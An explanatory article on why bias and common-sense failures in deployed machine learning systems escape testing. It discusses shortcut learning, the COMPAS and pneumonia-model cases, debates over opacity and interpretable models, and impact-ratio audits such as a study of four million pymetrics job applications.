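# Detecting bias and missing common sense in deployed machine learning systems

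## What bias and missing common sense mean in a machine learning system

A machine learning system produces predictions, decisions or text using a model, a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to a large set of examples. Banks use such systems to assess loan applicants, hospitals use them to read scans, and chatbots run on them. A deployed system is a model that an organisation has put to real use, together with the people and procedures around it.

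A deployed machine learning system is biased when it treats groups of people differently, for instance by wrongly flagging people of one race as criminals more often than people of another. It lacks common sense when it makes a mistake that almost any adult would avoid, such as advising a customer to return a rental car on foot. Ordinary testing often misses both kinds of failure, even in systems with excellent test results, because of how models learn and how developers test them.

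### Learning and testing

Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. It gathers records of past borrowers. Each record holds facts available at the time of the application, such as income, credit history and existing debt, and a label that records whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. A learning algorithm then adjusts a function until its guesses match the labels as closely as possible. Usually the function produces a score, and the bank picks a threshold that turns the score into a yes or a no. The procedure depends on patterns that connect the facts to the outcome. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning, that such patterns belong to a particular population and may be absent from another. Language models, which chatbots are built on, also learn from examples. Their basic training task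 is to predict the next word of existing text.

Nobody tells the algorithm why a borrower repaid. Any regularity in the records that improves the guesses will serve.

The standard way to check whether a model has learned something general or only memorised its examples is to split the records at random, train the model on one part and measure its performance on the other, the held-out test set. The headline figure is usually accuracy, the share of cases that the model gets right. Because accuracy is an average, it can be high even when the model does badly on some kinds of input. If 5% of the people in a test set belong to a minority, and the model is right for 97% of the majority and 60% of the minority, its accuracy is 95%. Accuracy is even less informative when the outcome is rare. *Classification* gives the example of a model that predicts that nobody will have a fatal traffic accident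 in the coming year. The model is almost always right but doesn't help identify who is at risk.

### Two senses of bias

In everyday speech, calling a decision biased is a criticism, but engineers often mean only that it differs systematically from a reference point. In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) complained that researchers switch between the descriptive and pejorative senses, which confuses the debate about when and how to respond to bias. International standards bodies have adopted the descriptive sense. Their AI standards define bias as a "systematic difference in treatment" of some objects, people or groups compared with others, as Smith (2023) sets out in *Operationalising AI bias standards*.

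Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, define the neutral sense of bias slightly differently, as systematic deviation from a norm. The norm determines the kind of bias. For example, a university's model for predicting which students will succeed is statistically biased if its predictions depart from the record of past students, and morally biased if they depend illegitimately on a student's gender. A model can have either kind of bias without the other, and the same code can be unbiased at one university and biased at another.

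Defining bias as deviation from a standard is very broad. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) objects that this would make every crime a bias, since crimes deviate from the standard of legal behaviour, and proposes defining bias as the violation of a symmetry that matters in the context. This is closer to what an investigator can measure, which is a systematic difference in a system's outputs linked to an attribute such as race or sex. Investigators can find this kind of bias by counting, but whether it is unfair is a separate question. A screening programme that flags older people more often for a disease that is more common in old age is biased in this descriptive sense, but few people would call it unfair. *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of the same textbook, discusses the moral reasons for objecting to differences between groups.

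### Three rates

The best-known figures in this field concern COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. The figures below are calculated from the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. "Higher risk" means any score above the "low" band.

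| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Accuracy | 64% | 67% |
| Selection rate: share of the whole group with a low-risk score | 41% | 65% |
| False positive rate: share of non-reoffenders with a higher-risk score | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: share of reoffenders with a low-risk score | 28% | 48% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable output, whether or not that output is correct. Regulators often divide one group's rate by another's to get the impact ratio. Calculating the two error rates also requires the true outcome. "Positive" here means the thing the model is looking for, so a false positive is a person with a higher-risk score who did not reoffend. The denominator of the false positive rate is everyone who did not reoffend, which is easy to confuse with everyone who got a higher-risk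 score. Accuracy barely differs between the two groups, but the score was far more often too harsh on Black defendants and too lenient on white defendants.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in ProPublica's data processing had kept too many reoffenders in the sample, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36% to 45%. The mistake barely changes the false positive and false negative rates. The true selection rates were probably a few points higher in both groups.

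Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, defended it by a different measure. Among defendants with a higher-risk score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so the label meant roughly the same thing for both groups. This defence and ProPublica's complaint can both be correct because the groups reoffended at different rates, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants in ProPublica's data. Suppose the score had flagged 72% of reoffenders in each group, and 63% of those flagged in each group had reoffended. It would then have flagged 696 of the 966 white reoffenders and about 409 white defendants who did not reoffend. That is a false positive rate of 27%, against 45% for Black defendants, and the whole gap comes from the difference in reoffending rates. Two groups of researchers proved in 2016 that when the underlying rates differ, only a perfect predictor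 can equalise all of these measures, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*. The underlying rates are also open to question, since ProPublica counted arrests, which depend partly on where the police look.

Anyone who reports bias has to specify which rate differs between groups. For example, UK police inspectors reported a difference in false positives in November 2026, when they said that facial recognition software wrongly flags people from ethnic minorities more often, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

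### Common sense

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described the problem in his 1959 paper *Programs with Common Sense*. The paper proposed an "advice taker", a program that people could improve by telling it things in sentences, without knowing much about its inner workings. This required the program to deduce what followed from each new sentence. McCarthy therefore defined a program with common sense as one that automatically deduces a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences from what it is told and what it already knows. The definition covers inference, but doesn't specify what the program should know at the start or how wide the class of consequences must be.

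More than half a century later, Davis and Marcus, in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015), emphasise knowledge of the everyday world. One of their physical examples is a sentence about someone who sticks a pin in a carrot and pulls the pin out, after which "it had a hole". Grammatically, "it" could be the pin, but anyone who has handled pins and carrots knows that the carrot has the hole. Their social example is a scene in *The Godfather* where the film producer Jack Woltz finds the severed head of his horse in his bed. Viewers grasp at once that this is a threat. Spelled out, the inference is that Tom Hagen, who arranged it, foresaw that Woltz would realise that Hagen had put the head there to make Woltz realise that Hagen could have him killed.

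Davis and Marcus judged that no program at the time could come close to making such inferences. Chatbots now explain the scene readily, so the failures that matter today are inconsistent ones, where a system applies everyday knowledge in most cases but not in others that look no harder. A common-sense failure is an error that ignores knowledge of the physical or social world that almost any adult would apply. Missing a rare disease on a scan does not count. Some social cases are debatable, because what every adult knows varies from place to place.

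### Shortcuts

Bias and common-sense failures can have the same origin. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a toy problem. The researchers trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on held-out pictures, but when the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its performance fell to the level of guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were and ignored what they looked like. At least three rules fit the original pictures (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller). Testing on similar pictures can't show which rule the network learned, because the test set contains the same accidental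 pattern.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data for a reason that does not hold in use. Image classifiers have recognised cows by the grass around them and failed on a cow at the beach. Geirhos and colleagues describe this example and another in which a model detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The model had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

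When the shortcut is connected to a social group, the system is biased. Amazon developed a hiring tool that learned from past human decisions that favoured men. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college. More generally, *Classification* points out that many features weakly correlated with sex, such as visits to a particular website, can together identify it with high accuracy, so a model may reconstruct an attribute that its developers have deleted.

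In other cases a system uses a shortcut in place of everyday knowledge. In June 2015 Davis and Marcus gave Google Translate the sentences "The electrician is working" and "The telephone is working". It chose the right German verb each time, one meaning "labours" and the other "functions". When they changed the subjects to "The electrician who came to fix the telephone" and "The telephone on the desk", it swapped the two verbs. The program had relied on which words tend to appear close together. Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, proposes a similar explanation for another error. Asked whether to walk or drive to a rental agency across the street to return a rental car, a language model may recommend walking, because walking is sensible for most short trips in its training text. Tang argues that the models contain the knowledge that the car has to be there but fail to use it. Tang inferred this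 from wrong answers and did not examine the models' internal workings, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that much bias has nothing to do with shortcuts. Fazelpour and Danks imagine a university where racism holds minority students back. A model trained on the university's records will predict lower success for these students, and its predictions will stay accurate as long as the racism continues. A test for shortcuts would find nothing wrong, because the pattern is the same in use as in training. Bias can also come from the labels, if "success" includes the opinions of prejudiced teachers, or from having too little data on some groups. For example, a face recognition model trained on photographs of celebrities will probably do worse on groups with few celebrities.

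The two failures also take different evidence to detect. A single high-risk score is not evidence of bias, because the defendant may well be a high risk. To detect bias, an investigator needs either many decisions along with the race or sex of the people concerned, or two versions of one case that differ only in race or sex. A common-sense failure is sometimes obvious from a single output, without statistics. But the pneumonia model's output was a diagnosis, and a wrong diagnosis based on a metal token looks like any other wrong diagnosis. The absurdity was in the model's reason, which the people checking a system cannot see if it is opaque to them.

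### Why some failures appear only after launch

A held-out test estimates how well a model will do on more cases from the same source. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue that many of the most consequential behaviours emerge only after deployment, when the source changes. The population may be new, as with the unfamiliar hospitals, or conditions may drift over time. Users adapt to the system and use it for purposes its developers never planned for. The model also operates alongside other software and people, and a fault can arise in the connections between them even if the model performs as it did in the test.

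A difference between groups that is harmless in one use of a model can be harmful in another. Fazelpour and Danks consider a model that predicts first-year grades at a university where minority students face extra difficulties in their first year. If the university uses the predictions to decide on admission, those students are disadvantaged. If it uses the same model to offer extra support, they may benefit. Acting on a prediction can also make it harder to check. A student predicted to drop out may get help and stay, and the records will then show the prediction as an error, even if the student would have dropped out without the help.

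If a fault occurs once in 10,000 cases, a test set of 5,000 cases has about a 61% chance of not containing it. A deployed system that handles a million cases a month will produce the fault about 100 times. The operator may still not notice, because some errors leave no record. A bank sees which borrowers default, but it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

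## The argument that opacity lets these failures persist

Critics of machine learning often blame opacity when a failure survives testing and launch. Opacity is the condition in which the people who need to know cannot tell why a system gives the outputs it gives. The argument runs as follows:

1. Organisations approve systems on aggregate performance, usually accuracy on held-out data.
2. A model can perform well on held-out data by using a shortcut.
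3. Nobody can see which features the model uses.
4. So a failure that comes from a shortcut stays in the system until it causes visible harm.

All three premises are empirical. The network that sorted stars from moons by position shows that shortcuts can produce good test results, but not how often deployed models rely on them. Organisations approve models in different ways, and some require more than a good average result. Whether someone can see the features a model uses depends on both the model and the person.

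Even if its premises are true, the argument depends on two disputable assumptions. The first is that nobody could find the shortcut by other means, such as changing an input and watching the output. The second is that people who could see the features would spot the bad one and act on it.

### Three sources of opacity

In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why a machine learning system may be opaque: secrecy, a lack of technical literacy, and the complexity of the model. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) gives much the same list. These reasons lead to different predictions about who could find a failure.

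If a company or government conceals how its system works, its own engineers could still find a failure, and disclosure would let outsiders find it too. If the information is available but the judge or doctor who relies on the system can't understand it, a hired specialist could find the failure. Complexity is the hardest obstacle, because even the people who built a large neural network can't find a failure just by reading it. The network combines its inputs through a mass of numbers that doesn't correspond to any human line of reasoning, and publishing those numbers would help only if someone had a method for interpreting them.

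A system can be opaque to different people for different reasons. Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that the documentation of the COMPAS reoffending score suggests people could follow the model if it were not a trade secret. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime and leaves the judge to take it into account, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

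*The Black Box Society* (Pasquale, 2015) focuses on secrecy, mostly in internet and finance companies. "Real" secrecy is a barrier such as a lock or a password. Legal secrecy obliges people who know something to keep quiet about it. Obfuscation is deliberate concealment after secrecy has broken down, such as answering a request for information with 30 million pages of documents. Pasquale calls the result of all three "opacity" and defines it as "remediable incomprehensibility", which implies that someone could end it. Disclosure alone may not be enough, because financiers have responded to transparency rules by making their transactions more complex. Pasquale therefore wants regulators to limit complexity that doesn't make things substantially more efficient.

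If secrecy makes failures hard to find, they should last longest where the insiders who could find them have little reason to look. Rudin argues that this is true of commercial risk scores. A prisoner may serve extra years because someone entered a wrong answer, while the company that sells the score loses nothing.

Secrecy doesn't always hide a failure, however. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google used air quality ratings from the company BreezoMeter. Rudin recounts that BreezoMeter's model rated the air ideal for outdoor activities when several other models rated it dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. People could see that the rating was wrong, but they couldn't find out why because the model was proprietary.

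### The pneumonia model

The best-known example supporting the opacity argument is a model that its developers decided not to use. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals would admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer.

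Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of records they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The project also tried a program that learned if-then rules. It was less accurate than the neural networks, but people could read what it had learned. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than other patients. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a project member's account, says that questioning this rule takes no medical background. The project's doctors regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, but when the team asked them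 about the rule, they concluded that the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than others.

Held-out accuracy couldn't reveal the danger, because the patients in the test set had received the same care as those in the training set. Suppose that 11% of all pneumonia patients die, that only 5% of asthmatics die because they get intensive care, and that 25% of asthmatics would die if sent home. Doctors need the 25% figure to decide whom to admit, but it isn't in the records, because hospitals did not send these patients home. The test records show a death rate of 5% for asthmatics, so correcting the model to predict 25% would lower its test score.

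Asthma is therefore a shortcut. It predicts survival because asthmatics get intensive care, which they would not get if a low predicted risk kept them out of hospital.

The team rejected the neural networks as too risky for real patients and used logistic regression instead. The logistic regression had learned the same pattern about asthma, but the team could correct it by changing a single weight. The team could also have repaired the networks, for example by retraining them without the asthmatic patients, but it worried mainly about other patterns that nobody knew of. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially aggressive treatment, a network might have learned to associate pregnancy with a lower risk of death and recommended against admitting them to hospital.

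Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients and 46 features, and fitted a more flexible kind of readable model. It adds up separate contributions from single features and from pairs of features:

*risk score = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …*

Doctors can view each *f* as a graph or heat map, and a standard formula turns the total into a probability of death. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. It learned the asthma pattern again. It also learned to predict lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which apparently justified the original team's worry about unknown patterns. The researchers suspected that earlier or more aggressive care was again the explanation.

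Even with a readable model, someone must be able to judge what it shows. The graphs show correlations, and Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing other features would change some of them. Whether a pattern is a fault also depends on the model's use. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) points out that the unrepaired model suits a health insurer, which wants to know how patients will fare with the care they normally get. A doctor choosing a treatment, however, needs to know what would happen without that care.

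The case is good evidence that a high test score can hide a dangerous shortcut. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the opacity argument, since the team refused to approve the networks based on their average performance and no patient came to harm. The team also used what the rule program had learned about asthma to infer what the networks had learned. Caruana and colleagues call this inference certain, but Caruana (2017) says only "probably" in slides for a talk.

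### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, organisations should use interpretable models rather than try to explain black boxes. An interpretable model has a restricted form, such as a short list of rules, that lets people follow how it reaches an output.

The usual alternative is to keep the black box and add an explanation, most often a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin objects that the imitation can't be perfect, since a perfect one would make the original unnecessary. If it agrees with the original in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%. It can also reproduce the outputs while giving the wrong reasons. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history, which both correlate with race. An imitation that uses race may match the model's predictions fairly well, but it would then attribute a defendant's prediction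 to race, which the model never used.

Rudin accuses ProPublica of this kind of mistake. ProPublica fitted its own model to the COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and inferred that COMPAS depended on race. Her criticism doesn't apply to the gap in false positive rates, which ProPublica calculated by counting defendants, without assuming anything about how COMPAS works.

Explanations can also be too vague to help. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that a classifier relies on. Rudin shows two almost identical maps for one image, one giving the evidence that it shows a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a flute.

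Many people assume that readable models are less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns. The main example is a program called CORELS, which searches for the list of rules that minimises

*share of training cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules.*

The penalty for each extra rule is λ. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point. CORELS produced three rules from the Broward County data, which predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Everyone else gets a prediction of no arrest. The true and false positive rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A long questionnaire also creates more opportunities for error. If clerks mistype 1% of answers, about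 73% of questionnaires with 130 questions will contain at least one mistake.

Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder version would require companies to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task. A later survey, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), describes a stricter rule under which the deployer must prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. According to the survey, black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for such decisions.

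Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more expertise and computation to build, and that a company can't easily make money from a model made of three simple rules. A more serious limitation is that Rudin's examples come from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision, and include no interpretable model that could replace a chatbot.

Some interpretable models are too large for anyone to read in full. Caruana and colleagues also built a model with 4,456 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For an individual patient, they could sort the terms by importance and look at the top few. But they acknowledge that experts can't carefully examine every term in a model of that size, so a bad pattern could go unnoticed before launch.

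A readable model can also be biased. The three CORELS rules rely on age and criminal history, so they may well produce different error rates for Black and white defendants. Someone would have to count the errors to find out. But reading the rules makes it easier to argue about whether they are fair.

Rudin's claim that readable models would expose shortcuts is sometimes too strong. In one study, a neural network for X-rays had picked up on the word "portable", which appeared on images from a particular type of machine. The researchers who built the network noticed this themselves, although Rudin writes that it would never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model.

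### Auditing outcomes without explanations

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues accept that nobody can tell what an algorithm will do by reading its code, but argue that investigators can still prove discrimination. Suppose a hiring system selects fewer women than men. The gap might come from the outcome the designers chose to predict, the information they gave the model, or the examples they trained it on. It might also reflect differences between the applicants that arose before they applied. Investigators can examine each of the designers' choices. They can also change one detail of an application and rerun the model to see whether the decision changes, which they can't do with a human manager.

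This is a good reply to worries about complexity, but it depends on overcoming secrecy. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge this and want a legal requirement to store the training data and every component of the algorithm and make them available for examination. They warn that without safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. How much auditors can see depends on the law and the vendor.

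The best answer to the objection is that investigators have to know what to look for. Discrimination law gives them a list of attributes, including race and sex, but no such list exists for shortcuts. Checking outcomes wouldn't have exposed the asthma problem, because asthmatics really did survive more often. But with only 46 features, someone could have switched each one in turn and found the asthma effect without looking inside the neural network. An X-ray is harder to test this way, because the shortcut could be a metal token or a word in the corner, and few people would think of removing it unless they already suspected it. Opacity therefore helps explain why an unexpected shortcut survives, but it is a poor excuse for missing a difference between men and women when investigators have the records and can run the model.

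### Human opacity

Kleinberg and colleagues also argue that human decisions are opaque, sometimes even to the people who make them. People lie about their reasons, and psychological research suggests that they often don't know their real reasons and make up a rationale afterwards. Hatherley and colleagues report a similar argument by John Zerilli and co-authors. If a bank accepts opacity in its loan officers, it seems inconsistent to reject a model for it.

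Hatherley and colleagues regard this as a powerful argument against refusing to use any opaque system, but they add that it leaves room for preferring an interpretable system when one is available. The argument also doesn't refute the claim that opacity lets failures persist. Kleinberg and colleagues themselves say that discrimination by people is so hard to prove largely because motives are hidden, so opacity lets human failures persist as well.

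An opaque doctor also differs from an opaque model. A doctor who can't fully explain a decision still knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Doctors also make different mistakes from one another, so one may catch another's, whereas a hospital that relies on a single model will repeat the same mistake with every asthmatic.

### Accuracy as a reason to trust a system

The philosopher Alex John London argues that in medicine, whether something works matters more than whether anyone can explain how. Hatherley and colleagues quote two of his examples: doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century without being certain how it works. Choosing a less accurate model puts patients at risk, and London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless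 there is good reason to expect benefits that make up for the risk.

"Accuracy" can refer to very different kinds of evidence. Confidence in aspirin rests on what happened to people who took it. The evidence for the pneumonia networks was only that they could predict what happened to patients whose treatment doctors had already chosen. To get comparable evidence, the team would have had to let a model influence admissions and see how patients fared. They did plan a clinical trial, but they limited themselves to readable models because a trial would expose patients to whatever the model had learned. Inspecting a model can help researchers decide whether it is safe enough to try.

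Hatherley and colleagues add that even an accurate model may not improve patients' health, because the result depends on how doctors respond to it. They cite interviews in which some pathologists wanted a system only to point out suspicious areas of an image, and said it didn't have to be very accurate. Doctors may also ignore a system they can't understand. These are reasons to measure patients' outcomes as well as the model's accuracy. London's argument is hard to reject if a proper trial shows that patients do better with a black box than with the readable alternative.

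### Whether seeing a model helps people catch its errors

The opacity argument would be much weaker if people who could see how a model works still missed its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,800 online participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. All participants saw the same predictions, but only some saw how the model calculated them, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom. The researchers also varied whether the model used two features or eight.

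The key test was an imaginary apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overpriced because it didn't account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, those who could see the calculation corrected this mistake less than those who could not. People who saw the two-feature version were better at guessing the model's predictions. But they didn't follow those predictions any more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their estimates. The researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average, and got very similar results.

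In the third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated every price before they learned about the model, and seeing the calculation no longer made a significant difference to how well they corrected the mistake. The researchers suspected that in the earlier experiments the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, with 800 participants, they warned some people that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Those who saw the calculation again did worse if they hadn't been warned, but there was no significant difference between the groups that had.

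These experiments are good evidence that a more transparent display does not necessarily make users more vigilant. However, they involved members of the public and a single pricing task, and the researchers acknowledge that results might differ with experts or other kinds of model.

The best reply to the objection is that the researchers used the model's readability to design their test. They saw from its coefficients that it would greatly overprice extra bathrooms, so they invented an apartment to exploit this. They note that such analysis would have been harder with a black box. Readability also helped the pneumonia team, whose doctors discussed a strange rule about asthma at a project meeting. In both cases people were studying the model itself, whereas the participants were using it to make one estimate after another. Separate experiments would have to test whether access to a model's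 workings helps auditors. But doctors using a readable model while admitting patients might still miss the asthma rule, even if their hospital relied on them to notice it.

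## Evidence from the decision records of deployed systems

An investigator with access to a system's decision records can look for bias without understanding the model. They collect the decisions the system has made about real people, group them by an attribute such as race or sex, calculate a rate for each group, and test whether chance could explain any difference.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

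The simplest rate to compare is the selection rate, because it doesn't depend on whether the decisions were correct. The impact ratio expresses the gap between two groups as a fraction:

*impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group*

Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, a disparity large enough to investigate. A low ratio can also arise by chance, especially when few people applied, so investigators add a significance test. The usual choice is the pooled two-proportion z-test:

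*z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )*

Here *s₁* is the selection rate of the group in question, *s₂* is that of the group with the highest selection rate, and *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers of applicants in the two groups. The selection rate of both groups combined, *p*, is the best estimate of every applicant's chances if group membership makes no difference. In that case, *z* falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time.

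An investigator's findings depend greatly on which decisions they group together. Suppose one company's software screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job. The numbers below are invented, but the example follows one in Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate | z |
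|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 240 of 400 (60%) | 420 of 600 (70%) | 0.86 | −3.3 |
| Finance job | 360 of 600 (60%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 0.67 | −6.2 |
| Both jobs pooled | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 580 of 1,000 (58%) | 0.97 | −0.9 |

For the finance job, *p* is 520 ÷ 1,000, or 0.52, and the formula's denominator is 0.032. The gap of −0.20 is about 6.2 times that, far too large to attribute to chance. But the pooled figures pass both tests, because the software's preference for Black applicants for the warehouse job nearly cancels its preference for white applicants for the finance job, though this doesn't help Black applicants who wanted the finance job.

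Investigators need both tests. The gap in the warehouse figures is almost certainly real, but it is too small to breach the four-fifths rule. If the finance job had attracted only ten applicants from each group, and the software had recommended six white and four Black applicants, the ratio would still be 0.67, which breaches the rule, but *z* would be only −0.9, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

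The rule comes from guidelines that four US government bodies adopted in 1978. Seven years earlier, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the Supreme Court had decided that a hiring requirement can be unlawful because of its effects, even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. The guidelines may not last much longer. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concludes that they are unconstitutional because they make employers liable for unequal effects regardless of likely intent, and so push them to take race into account. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law on job discrimination, has asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

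National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) points out that the statute would still allow people to sue over unequal effects. A separate proposal on the same agenda may matter more to researchers, because it would end employers' duty to keep records that allow analysis by race and sex. Calculating an impact ratio requires such records, whether or not official guidelines exist.

### Four million job applications

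Pooling has concealed adverse impact in practice. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed the records of pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for other companies. The data cover 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics supplied the data voluntarily and could ask the researchers to remove confidential information, but it couldn't veto their findings.

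Applicants to these positions played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in the role from random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, it declined to recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues count these applications as rejected, because the average position drew 2,404 applications and recruiters were unlikely to look at those pymetrics didn't recommend.

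Researchers at pymetrics had earlier compared selection rates across all applications pooled together and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result with pooled data, then tested each position separately, following the US guidelines.

| | Pooled selection rate | Ratio to the white rate | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
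|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 47 of 883 | 14.74% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 82 of 772 | 25.87% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 6 of 748 | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 4 of 877 | 0.82% |

About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black people, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. If Black and Asian applicants had been recommended for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have advanced. Grouping the positions by occupation again hid the adverse impact, except in architecture and engineering.

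In its summary of the research, Stanford HAI describes the 26% figure as a share of Black applicants, but in the paper it is a share of applications. Stanford HAI also claims that the tools increase racial bias. The study can't show this because it doesn't compare the results with how the same employers would have hired without the tools.

Testing hundreds of positions is bound to produce some false alarms. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many tests, to keep the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. Without it, they would have counted 136 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants instead of 82. Chance could also create apparent disparities because each group is compared with whichever group did best, and a group can do best partly through luck. But luck should have affected Hispanic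 applicants about as much as Black applicants, since the two groups were similar in size, and only six positions had adverse impact on Hispanic applicants. Most of the disparity for Black applicants is therefore probably real.

The disparity arose even though the games don't overtly reveal anyone's race and pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model before use. In an earlier study that pymetrics paid for, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that the models' training included a constraint against adverse impact. Such a constraint can only work on the people in the training data, who may differ from the people who later apply for a particular job. Bommasani and colleagues didn't test whether this difference explains the disparity, but their results show why checking a model during training can't replace counting its real decisions.

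### The same people rejected everywhere

Because pymetrics gave each applicant a single ID, the researchers could also follow people from one employer to another. They looked for systemic rejection, where the software rejects someone for every one of the several jobs they apply for. This happened to 10% of the people who applied for four positions and 4% of those who applied for ten. For a rough comparison, if every position independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, about 3% of people would be rejected for all four positions and about 0.02% for all ten.

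The researchers' own baseline was more careful. It used each position's actual rejection rate to estimate how often several different people, each applying to one of the positions, would all be rejected. Systemic rejection was more common than this baseline for every number of applications. One likely reason is that pymetrics kept each person's game results for 330 days and reused them for new applications. Different models often gave similar weight to the same results, so one poor performance could lead to rejection from several jobs. Pymetrics also used 42 of its models for more than one employer.

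Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Systemic rejection there was about as common as would be expected if the companies had decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess may be peculiar to centralised screening. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Kline and colleagues designed their fictional applicants to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and many recruiters may independently reject a weak one. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality, so they can't say whether the people who were rejected everywhere would have done the jobs well.

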